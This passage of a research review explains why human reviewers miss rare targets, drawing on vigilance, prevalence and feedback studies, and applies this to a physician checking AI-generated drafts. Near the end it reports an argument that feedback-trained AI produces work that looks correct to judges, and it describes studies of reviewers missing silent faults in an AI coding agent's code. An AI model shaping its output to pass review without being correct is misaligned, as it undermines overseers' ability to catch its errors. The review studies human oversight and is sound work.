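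Breast screening is similar. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer may be present on 0.5% of screening images, while 5–10% of cases have findings suspicious enough to need more tests. Radiologists are therefore used to reporting that something may be wrong. This habit could keep their criterion lower than expected from the rarity of cancer alone, and may partly explain why it moved so little in the clinic. It is less likely to keep them from missing a particular rare sign, since people in the continuous-search experiments still missed a rarer target when they were also responding to a common one.

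### Laboratory studies of radiologists that found little or no effect

In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence did not change how accurately radiologists read images in a laboratory. This need not contradict the clinical result because, as Evans and colleagues explain, Gur's group measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Readers rate how suspicious each case looks, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. If a reader becomes more reluctant to report disease and lowers all her ratings by the same amount, the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUC.

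AUC can stay the same even when the miss rate changes greatly. The physician with a d′ of 2.56 has an AUC of about 0.96 whether she uses a criterion of 0 and misses 10% of the harmful drafts or uses a criterion of 1.8 and misses 70%.

Gur and his colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in the criterion, so the two sets of results are compatible. The 2003 finding is still evidence that rarity did not make the radiologists worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, but it does not show that they would have recommended further tests for the same patients at every prevalence.

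*An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues that varied only how many abnormal images radiologists expected. In each, 22 radiologists with at least six years' experience after registration read 30 chest X-rays, of which 15 were abnormal. Depending on the condition, the researchers told them that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal, or gave them no number. The radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17–18 seconds when they expected 22.

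The extra time does not seem to have made them more accurate. According to Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found that readers looked longer when they expected a higher prevalence, but their accuracy did not differ. This is a counterexample to the idea that people who expect fewer targets always miss more, but it covers only a narrow range of prevalence. The lowest prevalence that Reed's radiologists expected was 30%, about a hundred times that of breast cancer in screening. Eight seconds may also be enough to find most abnormalities on a single chest X-ray.

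*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which compared ten radiologists with novices, reports the result that least fits the usual account that people miss rare targets more often. The participants looked for several kinds of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%, and the radiologists did worse on the most common kind. Very serious lesions tend to be rare in daily practice, so radiologists may have learned to give them more weight than common, harmless ones, which could more than offset the effect of rarity. But each kind of lesion had its own prevalence, so the effect of prevalence is hard to separate from the effects of the lesion's visibility and importance, and ten radiologists are too few to settle the matter.

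### Covert tests at airports

Undercover tests of airport security have produced much higher miss rates than any of these studies. In an internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2015, screeners failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. Police Magazine (2007) reported that in the previous year, screeners had failed 75% of 70 tests with bomb materials and parts in Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare.

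Covert tests check a whole checkpoint, not just the person reading the X-rays, though researchers sometimes cite their results as evidence of the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, for example, puts the 95% beside the 30% from the mammography study. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes role players who try to take prohibited items through. They may succeed because of a poor body search or a skipped procedure. In the tests at Los Angeles and O'Hare, undercover agents had the fake bombs on them, so some of the bombs may never have appeared in the baggage images. The role players can also choose items that are hard to recognise and hide them well.

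The tests also lacked a comparison in which the same items went through a checkpoint where half the passengers carried one, so we cannot tell from the failure rates how much rarity contributed. A rough calculation suggests that it was not the main cause in 2015. If rarity lowered z(hit rate) by 0.65, as in the mammography study, the screeners would still have missed about 84% of the items without it, compared with the actual 95%.

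Reading images well does help in covert tests, however. At one European airport, how well screeners detected threat images planted in their scans predicted how well they did in 1,184 covert tests. An organisation can run a similar test on its own reviewers by sending known harmful outputs through the whole process. It can likewise expect to learn whether the process works, but not why a particular output got through.

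### Who finds rare targets, and what training changes

People differ widely in how well they find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which three of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Some of this spread may be luck, because low-prevalence experiments usually give each person few targets.

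The same paper reports a larger test in which 141 students searched for a T among 24 letters. Their hit rate minus their false alarm rate averaged 0.56 when half the displays contained a T, and 0.40 when 10% did. Students who did well at 50% prevalence also tended to do well at 10%, with a correlation of 0.67. Visual working memory capacity (how much a person can keep in mind of what they have just seen) correlated much more weakly with performance at 10%, at 0.29, as did performance on a vigilance task. Together with attentional control and introversion, these measures accounted for more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets.

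The correlation of 0.67 is useful because a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can be short, while a realistic one may need thousands of items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* suggests that employers could use tests of this kind to choose screeners. If the result holds for professionals, a balanced test would help identify the better reviewers, but it would still overestimate how many harmful items each will catch at work.

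The detection of rare targets correlated even more strongly (0.79) with how long people took to answer that there was no target. Duke University (2013) similarly reported that 206 US airport security staff were much slower in a laboratory search test than students and other civilians, who were sloppier. Neither result shows that searching slowly improves detection, and forcing people to slow down did not help in the 2007 experiments.

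Donnelly and colleagues review other traits linked to good screening. Attention to detail predicts accuracy in searching X-rays of baggage, and perfectionists are both more accurate and faster. People who find uncertainty hard to bear raise more false alarms in a related task, which involves watching coloured squares that keep changing. Some screeners are consistently better than others at telling threats from harmless objects. This ability seems to decline modestly with age, and years in the job do not make up for the loss.

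Training mainly improves recognition. In a study by McCarley and colleagues that the same review describes, people who practised searching baggage images looked at fewer harmless objects and became much better at recognising a threat once they looked at it. They were no more likely to look at the threat in the first place, and part of the improvement applied only to the threats they had practised with. Training helps most with homemade bombs because they are less familiar than guns and knives.

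## Whether reviewers get worse as a session goes on

Even well-trained, motivated reviewers may miss more harmful outputs the longer they read. In the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines during long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to care, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on the work of tank crews. Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of theories in the field.

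### Mackworth's clock

Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one equal step every second. Now and then it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev reports 12 jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, no more than 1% of the movements were jumps, which is about as rare as harmful drafts in the clinic.

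When people watched for two hours without a break, their detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour (up to 15% in some accounts) and then more slowly until the end. Later experiments gave similar results. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just above 50%. These observers were already missing 15–30% of the signals at the start, so only some of their misses were due to time on task.

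The decline in performance usually happens early in a session. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a review of many tasks, which found that the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurred in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, performance can decline within a few minutes.

Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered fully. Another group waited for a telephone call while watching the clock. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and told them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling participants that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals didn't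 help either.

### Tired, bored or reluctant

According to one group of theories, watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. People rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than memory search or mental arithmetic, and in one study participants' reported fatigue more than doubled over 40 minutes. Performance also tends to decline more when events follow each other quickly or when observers must compare each event with a standard they have memorized. Recovery after a rest fits these theories too, though it would also fit most of the others.

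Other psychologists think that watching gives people too little to do, so their attention drifts. Donald Broadbent wrote in 1958 that a person who observes one source for a long time will at times briefly take in something else. Experiments in the 1960s support this idea. People who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours missed many signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all. But when Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined faster than usual. The high workload ratings don't show which explanation is right either, because frustration contributes a good deal to them, and a bored person may be as frustrated as an overworked one.

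A third explanation is that observers become more reluctant to respond as they learn how rare the signals are. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people typically begin by reporting more signals than there are, then report fewer until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. If this is right, much of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing during a session. People who first practise with frequent signals do better later, even when signals have become rare, which would make sense if they still expect signals to be common.

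Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain every decline in vigilance, and think several causes often operate together. They also cite experiments in which jumping spiders' performance declined over about twelve minutes, much as people's does, and declined less after caffeine. Some of the effect may therefore have simpler causes than daydreaming or a change of expectations.

The theories predict different patterns of error. Depleted attention should reduce d′, the ability to tell targets from other things, while growing reluctance should raise the criterion, c. Mind-wandering is harder to identify because it can look like both changes. Suppose the physician in the clinic catches 90% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones when she is paying attention. Later in the morning, she approves one draft in five without taking it in, so her hit rate falls to 72%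 and her false alarm rate to 8%. Under the standard formulas, d′ drops from about 2.6 to 2.0 and c rises from 0 to 0.4, although neither has changed for the drafts she actually reads.

### The dispute over what declines

Two studies published in 1963 disagreed about whether d′ falls during a session. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter but d′ did not fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell, even when people knew how the signals were distributed. Their observers watched a clock hand that moved continuously and occasionally paused. In 1968 Jane Mackworth compared this clock with the jumping one that Norman Mackworth had used, and found that d′ fell only with the continuous clock. By 1977 there were several dozen such analyses, and John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that the criterion nearly always becomes stricter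 over a session. d′ fell less often, typically by about 20% when it did.

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that d′ falls during a session only when events come quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the observer must also compare each event with a remembered standard. He tested this with sounds. Some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the burst itself. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. For each task, one group heard 15 sounds a minute and another heard 30, for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, but d′ fell only in the group that had to remember the loudness at the faster pace.

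Sixteen years later, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found losses of d′ in many other kinds of task. The average loss was 0.73 on a standardised scale, though half of the conditions were at 0.55 or below. A faster pace made the loss much larger when people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, but it slightly reduced the predicted loss when tasks that relied on memory used letters, digits or other symbols. Parasuraman's rule may therefore be a poor guide to reading text.

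Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses were measurement errors. Observers in vigilance tasks often make almost no false alarms. When they become more reluctant to respond, their hits can fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the calculated d′ drops even if their sensitivity hasn't changed.

Suppose, for example, that an observer's true d′ is 4 throughout a session, but her criterion rises from 0.5 in the first half to 1 in the second. Her hit rate falls from about 93% to 84%, and her false alarm rate from about 0.6% to 0.1%. With only 100 harmless items in each half, she may well make no false alarms in either. The experimenter must then replace both zeros with the same small rate. If that rate is 0.5%, d′ appears to fall from 4.1 to 3.6.

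The three psychologists supported their argument with a task in which participants responded whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The other group also saw occasional lures, names of creatures without four legs, which were as common as the targets and much easier to confuse with them. When the analysis treated all non-targets alike, d′ seemed to fall in both groups. When it compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, d′ no longer fell, but the criterion still rose.

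Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that this argument does not account for much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Many older experiments had more false alarms or used confidence ratings, which avoid most of the problem. However, a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021) supports the criticism of newer tasks, because measured sensitivity declined only among participants whose false alarm rate was already close to zero.

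McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested for all three kinds of change at once by varying the strength of the signals and comparing how often 99 young adults responded to each strength in the first and last blocks of a visual task. If people demand more evidence, the curve of response rate against signal strength shifts towards stronger signals. If they discriminate less well, the curve becomes less steep. If their attention lapses, they miss even very strong signals, which lowers the top of the curve. All three changes occurred. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to Luna's data in 2022, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

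Work from 2025 has not ended the disagreement. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend a task in which images follow one another without a break and the targets are those that stay on the screen slightly longer. Detection in this task falls within about three minutes, so researchers can measure the decline several times in one sitting, but they still need to induce more false alarms. In a conference abstract, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) report that d′ fell and the criterion rose over time in 56 people who did this task with targets on 10%, 15% or 20% of the images. The abstract does not give the false alarm rates needed to judge whether the fall in d′ is real.

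The evidence is most consistent for a rising criterion. Lapses probably account for part of what earlier researchers took to be lost skill. A real loss of sensitivity (d′) also seems possible, but mostly in tasks that leave people no time to look twice.

### Radar operators and baggage screeners at work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers doing artificial tasks. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but knew of only four earlier studies of it in real work.

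Two of these concerned radar. A brief British report from 1944 described declines after 30 minutes among operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. It did not give the number of operators. A later study mixed simulated data into the live air traffic that 16 operators were monitoring, and found no decline.

At an international airport, researchers compared screeners who worked their usual 20 minutes with others who could continue for up to 60 minutes and take a break when they chose. Both groups detected about the same percentage of the fictitious threats in the X-ray images, but with only 22 screeners, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Detection declined over time when images arrived at a high rate, which suggests that session length matters more when people have to hurry. Screeners who could decide when to stop said they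 felt more engaged.

The fourth study used records from the Norwegian breast screening programme, covering 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases after a break, the radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, a fall of 5%. They also recalled 10 fewer healthy women per 1,000, a fall of 19%. The records did not include cancers the radiologists missed, and radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later, so the cause of the small decline in cancers found is uncertain.

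### Two readers in opposite orders

In English breast screening, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order. If both tire towards the end of a batch, neither is fresh for the last women's mammograms. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) sets out a trial of a simple remedy, in which the two experts start from opposite ends of the batch.

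Software randomly assigned each batch, usually of 30 to 50 women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders by its two readers. Some batches in both groups ran in reverse appointment order, so a reader who noticed the reversal could not tell which group the batch belonged to. The researchers calculated that they would need about 550,000 women in each group to detect an increase of one cancer found per 2,000 women. The trial ran in 46 centres from 2012. Using opposite orders did not improve cancer detection.

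This null result is good evidence against reversing the order as a remedy, but weaker evidence against the idea that readers get worse over a batch. Suppose each reader's miss rate rose steadily from 20% to 30% over a batch, and the two readers missed cancers independently. Together they would miss 6.3% of cancers when reading in the same order and 6.2% when reading in opposite orders. About 1% of the women had cancer, so the readers would find one more cancer per 60,000 women by using opposite orders. Even a trial this large could not have detected such a small benefit, and the real benefit might be smaller still, because the same faint tumours are hard for both readers to see.

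### A million women's mammograms

The same trial provided much more direct evidence, because its software recorded the time of every decision. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later used these times to examine how the experts' performance changed with the number of cases they had read since their last break. Their 2024 analysis covers 1,069,566 women and 360 experts. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years, which let the researchers estimate how many the experts had missed. They counted a gap of at least 20 minutes without a decision as a break and followed sessions for up to 200 cases, which took most experts more than two hours.

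| Cases since the last break | Women recalled for more tests | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, while the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the drop from the first recall rate to the last would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with time on task and that experts should be able to read for as long as they like.

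Differences between the women are unlikely to explain the decline in recalls. In the trial's reversed batches, the cases that came late for one reader came early for the other, and both readers still recalled fewer women as they went on. The decline also held when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so it was not caused by quick, confident readers choosing to work longer.

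The evidence that detection held up is weaker than the evidence that recalls fell. For every five additional cases, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to an estimated fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Over 100 cases, the estimated fall is about 4%, close to the 5% in Norway. A large early decline is unlikely, since the interval allows a fall of at most about 6% in the first 50 cases.

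A change in the criterion could account for all of these figures. The recall rates imply that false recalls fell from roughly 3.9% to 2.5% of healthy women. If d′ stayed the same, the corresponding criterion shift of about 0.2 would reduce a hit rate of 80% to about 74%, a relative fall of 8%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour this explanation, and suggest that experts search for less time and demand more evidence as the session goes on, as in Wolfe's account of rare targets. In that case the experts did not become more skilled during the session, and the change that reduced false recalls may also have led them to miss a few cancers.

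Readers go back to flagging more cases after a break, especially a long one. They recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), a smaller study of seven readers at one centre, had already reported higher recall in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

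Radiologists have done much worse over time in some laboratory tests. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six earlier studies. The hit rate fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays, but rose by 15 points in sets of 27 mammograms. The fall for CT scans might be unusually large because the scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down when they were unsure. However, none of the studies was designed to measure changes over time, and most used only a few case orders, so the difficult cases may have come late.

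### What a reader of AI drafts shares with a radar operator

The physician's task has some of the features that make a decrement likely, but lacks the ones that seem to matter most.

| Feature of the task | What research has found | The physician reading drafts at her own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Items arrive quickly at a pace the observer does not control | Detection is lower and usually declines more | Absent, unless a quota or a long queue sets the pace |
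| Signals disappear after a moment | Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection declines with brief signals but not with lasting ones | Absent, because the draft stays on the screen |
| The observer must compare items with something in memory | d′ is more likely to fall, especially when items come quickly | Present when she checks a dose from memory, but less so with the patient's record beside the draft |
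| Signals are hard to distinguish from the background | Detection is lower and less stable over time | Often present, since a wrong dose can look plausible |
| Signals are rare and unpredictable | Detection is lower, and the criterion rises more over time when signals are rarer | Present |

The features she shares with the radar operator mostly encourage a stricter criterion, while fast pacing and brief signals are more closely associated with losses of d′. Mammography is therefore a better guide to her work than Mackworth's clock. Like the experts in England, she will probably read faster and flag less as the morning goes on. If her criterion rose from 0 to 0.2, as theirs may have done over 200 cases, her hit rate would fall from 90% to about 86% and her false alarm rate from 10% to about 7%. That drop in hit rate is much smaller than the one rare targets caused in most of the prevalence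 experiments.

The comparison has limits. Breast screening experts in England read at least 5,000 cases a year, and some can tell within a fraction of a second that a mammogram looks abnormal. They may lose little accuracy by looking for less time, whereas a physician who skims a draft may never reach the sentence with the wrong dose. Shalev gives proofreading as an everyday example of the vigilance decrement, since a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence and harder to spot in a long text. This seems plausible, but the clock experiments did not test it.

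If the physician's employer expects a draft every 20 seconds, she can no longer slow down when something looks odd. The early declines seen in the laboratory are then a better guide to her performance than the breast screening results. The same is true for someone who must approve a live agent's actions within a few seconds.

A clinic can check part of this from its own records by comparing reading times and the share of drafts flagged at different points in a session. If both fall, the physician has probably become quicker and more reluctant to flag. The clinic will find it much harder to establish whether she also misses more harmful drafts, because a session of 200 drafts contains only about two harmful ones.

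## What carries over from searching images to reading AI output

Most of the evidence so far comes from people looking at pictures, letters or clock hands. A physician reading AI drafts has a different task, and several of the differences could change how the rarity of harmful drafts affects her ability to catch them.

Someone searching luggage for a gun knows what guns look like, but a reader of AI output may not know what form the harm will take. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI for AI safety research, argues that AI systems are likely to make errors unlike human errors, and that reviewers may struggle to identify them. Training on human feedback also favours work that looks correct to human judges. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but if it is right, harmful and harmless outputs will look more alike, and d′ will be low at any prevalence.

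People also disagree about what counts as harm. Two doctors will usually agree that a dose is wrong, but they may disagree about whether a blunt reply to an anxious patient is harmful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes judgments about justice and fairness among the tasks of human overseers.

Text and code take longer to inspect than most pictures, and the records of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can take even longer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an overseer may have to follow an agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other components, all of which appear faster than a person can review them. This gives reviewers more reason to stop reading early.

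Finally, participants in many laboratory experiments learn after every answer whether they were right, while physicians rarely do. Feedback may matter more than any of the other differences, because without it, rare targets can lead people to flag more items instead of fewer.

### How a category widens when clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and nobody received feedback. Half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for some students, but for the others this share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

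The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell suddenly instead of gradually. Asking people to judge the same colour the same way throughout did not stop it either. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants made the shift somewhat smaller. When blue dots became more common, people's category of blue narrowed.

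The last of the seven experiments was the most like reviewing text. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for research on people. The proposals averaged 25 words and stayed on the screen until the student decided. The researchers had sorted them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from several hundred US residents. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching.

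The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for one group and fell to about 4% for the other. Students in the second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. Like the physician, the students read at their own pace and applied a standard that people disagree about.

But the experiment provides little evidence about clear cases. At 4% prevalence, each student saw only about three unethical proposals among the last 72, too few to show whether rarity made students miss them. The proposals were also so short that nobody had to search for the objectionable part.

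Unethical proposals had also been common at first, before becoming less common. A reviewer whose stream has contained 1% harmful drafts since her first day has not seen such a decline. She would see one if the clinic trained her on a set with many harmful drafts before moving her to the live stream, or if the developer greatly improved the model.

### Why feedback can reverse the effect of rarity

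Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback. They analysed the answers of 51 people, who each judged 600 dots in each condition. Of the first 200 dots, 50% came from the blue half of the range, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did.

When people learned after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue once blue dots became rare, and even failed to call some of the bluest dots blue. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as in Levari's experiments. Their d′ hardly changed in either condition, so the difference was almost entirely in the criterion.

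Lyu and colleagues suggest that people correct themselves using whatever information they have. Without feedback, people have only their long run of "not blue" answers, which makes them suspect that they are too strict about calling a dot blue. With feedback, they can see their errors. As blue dots become rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so people become stricter.

In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. The results were similar, but the order of the conditions mattered. People who had just practised with feedback and rare targets stayed strict when the feedback stopped and did not widen their idea of what counted as a target. A reviewer may likewise bring the strictness she learned in training to a job where nobody corrects her.

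These experiments showed one object at a time, but feedback seems to matter in visual search as well. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) asked people to find a T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at 20% and gave up sooner on displays without one. Among the 98 people without feedback, neither misses nor search times changed reliably, but false alarms rose. These results come from a conference poster, and 20% prevalence is still far above the clinic's 1%.

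### Road hazards, faces and fingerprints

Like harmful text, road hazards vary more in form than guns in luggage do. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people a third of a second of video from a dashboard camera and asked whether it contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. With feedback after every clip, 16 people missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did.

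Letting another group correct their answers did not remove the effect, and neither did explaining it to people in advance. The effect grew as hazards became rarer, down to 1% prevalence.

However, the effect depended on feedback. Kosovicheva and colleagues tested one group that learned nothing about individual answers and another that heard only about the hazards they missed. The researchers told people that hazards would be "relatively rare" and showed them their overall accuracy every 60 clips, but this did not have the same effect as feedback after every clip.

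Fleck and Mitroff's searchers, by contrast, missed tools far more often when tools were rare, even without feedback. This may be because they knew roughly how common the tools would be, while the people watching for hazards knew only that hazards would be rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people who look for abnormal blood cells, likewise attributes the effect of feedback partly to the information it gives about how common targets are. If that is right, a manager who tells reviewers exactly how rare harmful outputs are could make them less willing to flag one, even if they never learn whether their decisions were correct.

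| Task | Share of items with a target | With feedback after every answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether dots are blue | 50% and 10% | People became stricter | People became laxer |
| Judging whether shapes are rounded | 50% and 10% | People became stricter | People became laxer, unless they had just practised with feedback |
| Finding a T among Ls | 80% and 20% | Misses rose | False alarms rose, but misses did not change reliably |
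| Spotting road hazards | 50% and 4% | Miss rate more than doubled | No low-prevalence effect |
| Finding tools, knowing roughly how common they were | 50% and 2% | Not tested | Misses rose from 10% to 31% |

Experts may be less prone to widen their categories. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners who received feedback missed more matches or mismatches, whichever was rare. Without feedback, examiners showed no shift in either direction. The low-prevalence effect also depended on feedback in the face-matching experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite.

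Boudry, Nador and Ramon (2024) report in *Determinants of Face Recognition* that the share of trials with a learned face affected how often people recognised one, and that the effect persisted after the share changed. But when every trial contained a learned face, participants had to pick one of three faces. This rule alone prevented them from missing a learned face by answering "none", so the experiment is a weak test of prevalence.

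### What to expect from a vague policy without feedback

Suppose the clinic tells its physician to flag any draft that "could harm the patient", and nobody tells her whether her decisions were right. The experiments suggest that if she worries she is flagging too little, she may start to flag drafts that are merely brusque or leave out a minor caveat. They also suggest that she may start to pass drafts she would once have questioned if she learns how rare harmful drafts are.

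The table shows the consequences for 10,000 drafts, of which 100 are harmful, if her d′ stays at 2.56. The shift of 0.4 in either direction is invented.

| What happens to her criterion | Harmful drafts missed | Harmless drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes stricter (c = 0.4) | about 19 | about 460 |
| It does not change (c = 0) | 10 | 990 |
| She becomes laxer (c = −0.4) | about 5 | about 1,870 |

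Concept change would therefore help her catch harmful drafts, but she would also flag many drafts needlessly. It could also mislead the clinic about whether the model has improved. Suppose 5% of drafts are clearly harmful and another 10% are borderline, and she flags 90% of the harmful drafts, 20% of the borderline ones and none of the rest. She flags 6.5% of all drafts. The developer then reduces the share of clearly harmful drafts to 1%. She still flags 90% of those, but her idea of harm has widened and she now flags half of the borderline drafts. Her overall rate is 5.9%, so a manager who counts flags will see only a small drop, even though clearly harmful drafts have fallen by 80%.

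The lack of feedback and the vague standard both make the physician more likely to widen her category of errors. But unlike people judging dots, she has a ready explanation for seeing few errors. She may conclude that the AI is good, and every error she misses will seem to confirm it. Levari's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would prevent widening, since people's category of blue widened even though they expected fewer blue dots.

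People might also learn from their own decisions how common each answer is. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) proposed that this can happen without feedback. A reviewer who learned this way that harmful outputs are rare would probably need stronger evidence before flagging one.

Feedback at work is also often one-sided. If colleagues complain about needless flags but nobody hears about the misses, the physician will learn mainly about her false alarms, as people in the laboratory do when targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody knows what effect intermittent feedback has, and suggest repeating their experiments with delayed or incomplete feedback.

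Both changes may well occur at once, in different kinds of decision. A vague idea such as an insensitive tone can broaden, and the physician can apply it just by reading the sentence. To catch a wrong dose, she must read as far as the dose, doubt it and perhaps open the patient's record, and a broader idea of harm will not make her do that. She could therefore flag more drafts for tone while missing more wrong doses. None of these experiments tested that combination.

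### Experiments with AI output

No published experiment seems to have varied how often AI output was wrong and measured what share of the errors people caught, though one may exist. The closest experiments either measured something else or did not use AI output.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) showed participants one, three or five AI errors, then measured how much they would bid to use the AI. The researchers expected more errors to reduce its use. A low bid would show that participants had lost confidence in the AI, but not how many errors they would find in its next answers.

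*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied prevalence and measured misses, but its participants labelled examples for AI rather than checking AI output. They missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one version of the task, they missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence. The prevalence effect can therefore occur in work that supports AI systems, which makes it more plausible in output review.

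In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. In about a quarter of the checks (312 of 1,272), the researchers had planted an error in the rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

Under the standard formulas, these overall rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. If the experts had had no bias toward accepting or disputing ratings (c = 0), they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also disputed about 29% of the correct ratings. Their main difficulty was therefore telling correct ratings from incorrect ones, which they could not have solved by disputing ratings more or less readily.

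Noticing an error did not always lead to action either. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. A clinic that counts how often reviewers edit a draft may therefore underestimate how often they notice errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants with at least basic Python skills each complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the supplied checks exposed, and in two it had a "silent" fault that the checks missed. The researchers warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

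The participants left 43 of the 71 silent faults unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required check, such as running an example, but often they only repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

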